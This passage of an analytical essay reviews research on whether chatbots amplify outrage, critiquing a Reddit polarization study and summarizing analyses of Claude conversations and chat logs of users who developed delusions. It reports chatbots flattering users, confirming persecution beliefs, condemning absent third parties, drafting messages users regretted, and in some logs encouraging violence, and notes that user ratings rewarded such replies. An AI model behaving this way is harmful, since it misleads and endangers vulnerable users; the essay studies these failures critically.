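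The researchers take these tests as evidence that Reddit was not already becoming more polarized. The tests do support that, but the first two also found large shifts in the opposite direction, about as big as the supposed effect of ChatGPT. A test that uses a date when nothing relevant happened should find almost no shift.

The effect was also about four times as large among authors who posted less often. The researchers think these people relied more on ChatGPT. But an average based on a few comments is less reliable than one based on hundreds, so infrequent authors' averages should also move back toward the middle more. In the comparison year, infrequent liberal authors moved 0.0084 toward the middle, which more than accounts for their estimated effect of 0.0082.

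The evidence that infrequent authors used ChatGPT has the same weakness. The study reports that their comments became about three words longer, as expected of text written with an LLM. But the comments of infrequent liberal authors had become 3.2 words shorter in the comparison year and stayed almost the same length in the winter of 2022–23, after ChatGPT's release. Longer comments are more likely to contain a political phrase, so the classification probably selected people who had happened to write long comments in those months.

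The measure of slant is also very noisy, which makes drift more likely. Its correlations with seven other automated measures were only about 0.001 to 0.03.

The August 2026 version of the study does not discuss drift back to the middle. It acknowledges only that the result is a deviation from the previous year's pattern rather than an absolute divergence. The researchers could test the objection by classifying authors using only their comments from June to August 2021, so that the classification period would not overlap with any of the periods they compare. If the effect remained about as large, drift would be a poor explanation.

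The study also proposes a mechanism, that LLMs agree with whatever post they are answering. Replies that a detector rated least likely to be human were closer in slant to the posts they answered than other replies were. But the detector seems unreliable on Reddit comments. On average it gave comments a 29 percent chance of being human, although three of the study's four periods came before ChatGPT existed. The replies it flagged were also longer, which gave them more room to repeat political phrases from the original post.

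### Slightly less hostility and no more anger

The drop in hostility is harder to explain as an artifact, because the researchers did not classify authors by how hostile they were. Hostility barely changed in the comparison year but fell by 0.03 to 0.04 SD in the two partisan groups after ChatGPT's release. Toxicity, a score for language that people would find rude or insulting, fell by less than 0.01 SD, which could be due to chance.

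ChatGPT may not have caused the drop in hostility. The midterm elections took place three weeks before its release, so only the months before the release included an election campaign. The comparison year had no congressional elections. People may have calmed down once the voting was over. The tests with false release dates covered slant but not hostility.

Hostility also fell more among frequent authors, who showed fewer signs of using ChatGPT by the study's measures. The researchers suggest that polite comments written with ChatGPT made other people more polite. The end of an election campaign could produce the same pattern, since the most active authors are probably the most caught up in elections.

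The study also measured expressed anger, using a program that scored each comment from 0 to 1, with an average of 0.152. Anger did not reliably rise in any group after ChatGPT's release. It fell by 0.0015 among frequent conservative authors and by 0.0069 among authors with no clear leaning, and did not change detectably among infrequent conservatives or among liberals.

This is one of the few measurements of anger in real political discussion around the time a chatbot was released, and it shows no sign that ChatGPT made r/politics angrier. But it covers only the first three months, when ChatGPT probably had no influence on most comments. The program also did not record whom people were angry at or whether they wanted anyone punished.

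### Chatbots that reply in public

Researchers studying forums like r/politics have to guess which comments a chatbot wrote. Grok's public replies on X avoid this problem because they appear under Grok's own name. Other users can also like and share these replies, so the research on moral contagion and on likes applies more directly to them than to a private chat. If Grok condemns a politician in front of thousands of people, its words can spread like anyone else's, and onlookers may learn from the likes what kind of comment does well.

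Likes would change Grok itself only if its developer, xAI, used them in training. OpenAI's experience with thumbs-up ratings suggests what could then go wrong. Likes on a public post might be an even worse guide than private ratings, because they come not only from the person who asked the question but also from people who enjoy seeing an opponent lose an argument.

Researchers could score Grok's replies with the classifier that Brady and colleagues trained on tweets, then check whether outraged replies earn more likes than calm ones on the same subject. They could also compare the outrage in a thread before and after Grok replies, as Chuai and colleagues did with fact-checks. Simply comparing threads with and without Grok would be misleading, because people often call on Grok when they are already arguing.

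### Moral verdicts in conversations with Claude

Private conversations are harder to study, but AI companies have access to them. *Who's in Charge?* (Sharma, McCain and colleagues, 2026) analyzed 1.5 million conversations with Anthropic's chatbot Claude. Two of the four researchers worked at Anthropic. The team used automated tools to rate and summarize the conversations so nobody had to read users' messages without permission.

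The researchers rated each conversation for three risks they consider disempowering: giving users false beliefs, replacing users' values with the chatbot's, and leading users to act against their own values.

| Risk | What it means | How it could apply to a quarrel with a sister (invented) |
|---|---|---|
| Reality distortion | The user could come to believe something false | Claude confirms that the sister is plotting against the user |
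| Value judgment distortion | The user leaves a moral judgment to the chatbot | The user asks whether the sister is a bad person and accepts the answer |
| Action distortion | The user leaves a personal decision or action to the chatbot | The user sends the sister an angry message that Claude wrote |

Severe risk was rare. The most common kind, reality distortion, appeared at a severe level in fewer than one in a thousand conversations. All three risks were more common in conversations about relationships, lifestyle, health or well-being than in technical ones.

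Some of the patterns come close to amplifying outrage. Claude confirmed some users' elaborate stories of persecution, sometimes with the single word "CONFIRMED". In other conversations it firmly judged people it knew only through the user, calling them "toxic", "narcissistic" or "abusive", and told the user what to do about the relationship. On Chi and colleagues' scale, condemning someone's character is the strongest form of agreement about blame.

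Claude also wrote complete personal messages that users appeared to send unchanged. Some users later regretted sending them, saying things such as "it wasn't me". Sharma and colleagues do not say how many of these messages were angry. Still, these cases show that a chatbot can lead users to send words they would not have chosen themselves, which could increase expressed outrage.

The overall rate is low partly because many conversations have nothing to do with personal problems. In an earlier analysis, Anthropic estimated that 2.9 percent of conversations with Claude were for purposes such as emotional support, advice and companionship. If every case of severe reality distortion occurred in those conversations, the rate among them would be 0.1 ÷ 2.9, or about 3.4 percent. The true rate is probably lower because some cases will have occurred in other conversations, and the figure is rough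 because the two estimates come from different samples. Still, the calculation shows why the rate for all users is a poor guide to the rate among people who come with a grievance.

### Users' ratings and the trend over time

Sharma and colleagues also found that, among conversations users had rated, those with a moderate or severe risk of disempowerment got a higher share of thumbs-up ratings than average. This was true for all three kinds of risk. These users were rating help with their own problems, so their ratings are more relevant than those of people who read about a stranger's quarrel.

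It also suggests that the April 2025 update was not a one-off accident. A company that trains its chatbot on such ratings will reward some of the conversations it should worry about. The researchers tested a preference model, which developers use during training to score replies by predicting which ones people would prefer. Its developers had trained it to favor helpful, honest and harmless replies, yet it sometimes gave the riskier reply the higher score.

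However, the higher ratings don't show that people enjoyed having their anger confirmed. Someone may give a thumbs-up because Claude was kind or wrote a difficult message for them. Most people never rate a conversation, and those who do may differ from the rest.

Among the conversations that users had rated, the share with moderate or severe risk rose between late 2024 and late 2025, particularly after May 2025. The rise coincided with the release of new Claude models, but the researchers don't know whether the models caused it. Different people may have started leaving ratings, or users may have begun to trust Claude with more personal problems. Conlon and Schwardmann found no increase in sycophancy when they sent the same messages to older and newer models. Both results could be correct if chatbots stayed about as agreeable while people began asking them riskier questions.

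### Chat logs from people who reported harm

*Characterizing Delusional Spirals through Human-LLM Chat Logs* (Moore, Anthis and colleagues, 2026) studied the most serious cases. It covers 391,562 messages in the chat logs of 19 people who had developed delusional beliefs while using chatbots and whose experience they or their families described as harmful. GPT-4o accounted for 81 percent of the messages for which the model could be identified.

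An LLM checked every message for 28 features, such as flattery or a claim that the chatbot was conscious. More than 70 percent of the chatbots' messages were sycophantic in some way. In 37.5 percent, the chatbot told users that they or their ideas had great significance.

One feature closely related to outrage is the chatbot validating a user's anger or violent feelings toward someone without endorsing violence. The LLM identified 912 such messages, and nine of the 19 logs contained at least five of them.

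The figure of 912 is very uncertain. The researchers checked ten of the messages that the LLM had flagged, and a majority of the human raters agreed with the LLM on only three. If the same share of all 912 were correct, the true number would be about 270, but with a sample of only ten, it could be anywhere from about 60 to 600. The raters also often disagreed with each other, scoring 0.41 out of a possible 1 for agreement. Even people seem to find it hard to decide when sympathy for an angry person becomes validation of the anger.

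The count of users' own violent thoughts is more reliable because two researchers read all 133 messages that the LLM had flagged and confirmed 82 of them. Only two of the 19 users sent five or more such messages, so the results depend heavily on a few people.

| What the chatbot did within three messages of a user's violent thought | Share of cases |
|---|---|
| Validated the user's feelings | 59.6% |
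| Discouraged violence | 16.7% |
| Encouraged or facilitated violence | 33.3% or 17% |

Moore and colleagues give both figures for encouragement in different parts of the paper. All the percentages in the table also depend on the LLM's labels for the chatbot's replies, which were much less reliable than the researchers' own check of the users' messages. In at least some of the logs, though, chatbots did encourage violence. One user, who believed an AI company had killed his AI girlfriend, threatened to kill people who worked there. The chatbot suggested that he first try to bring her back and, if he still wanted to "burn them" afterwards, do it with her beside him.

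### Outrage at an imagined wrong

Another summary in the paper describes moral outrage in its full sense. The user believed that AI was sentient and that OpenAI was committing genocide against it, and concluded that OpenAI's employees had to die. The user later died by suicide while messaging the chatbot.

When anger depends on a false belief, such as the belief that AI is sentient, a chatbot may contribute to outrage without saying anything angry, by agreeing with the belief that makes someone else look guilty. Researchers would need to look for support for such beliefs as well as validation of anger.

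Chatbots can also introduce an accusation themselves. In one of the other logs, the user cited articles and the opinions of people they knew as evidence against their own belief that an AI was conscious. The chatbot dismissed it and persuaded the user that they were in danger for discovering something that others had "worked very hard to suppress". This is a better example of amplification than a reply that repeats a user's own accusation, though it is unclear from the summary how angry the user became.

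### What such cases can and cannot show

All 19 people in the study had reported harm or had relatives who did, and the researchers left out logs without signs of delusion. We therefore can't use the study to estimate how often chatbots have this effect. It also has no comparison group of people who used chatbots just as much without being harmed, so we don't know whether chatbots were any less sycophantic with them.

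A large number of cases would not settle the matter. If one person in 10,000 (an invented rate) developed a delusion of persecution each year whether or not they used a chatbot, there would be 100,000 new cases a year among a billion users. Many of these people would tell their chatbot about the delusion, and some of the chatbots would agree. Journalists could then find thousands of alarming conversations even if chatbots had caused none of the delusions.

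Clinical records have the same limitation. Moore and colleagues cite a review of psychiatrists' notes that found 38 patients for whom a chatbot may have played a harmful role. The notes come from professionals who knew the patients, but can't show how the patients would have fared without a chatbot.

Surveys can show how many people might be exposed. According to surveys that the same paper cites, 16 percent of US adults have used AI for companionship and 24 percent have used chatbots for mental health. We can't learn from either figure how many of these users were angry at someone, what the chatbot replied or how they felt later. Asking people directly whether a chatbot had made them angrier would help only a little, since many might not notice or might think their anger was fully justified.

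Individual cases can still show what is possible. One authentic log in which a chatbot encourages revenge disproves a claim that chatbots never do so. With a complete log, researchers can also see whether the user or the chatbot first named a culprit, who first proposed punishment, and whether the user's language became angrier before or after the chatbot agreed. If the chatbot usually went first, it would be harder to argue that it was only reflecting what users already felt.

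To estimate how much anger chatbots cause, researchers would need to vary the replies that real users get. The eight-week field experiment on covert persuasion showed that this is feasible with thousands of people using a chatbot for their own purposes. In a similar experiment, researchers could randomly assign some users to a chatbot that offers other interpretations of a quarrel and the rest to an ordinary one. A day and a month after users in both groups had complained about someone, researchers could ask them how angry they still were and whether they wanted that person punished.
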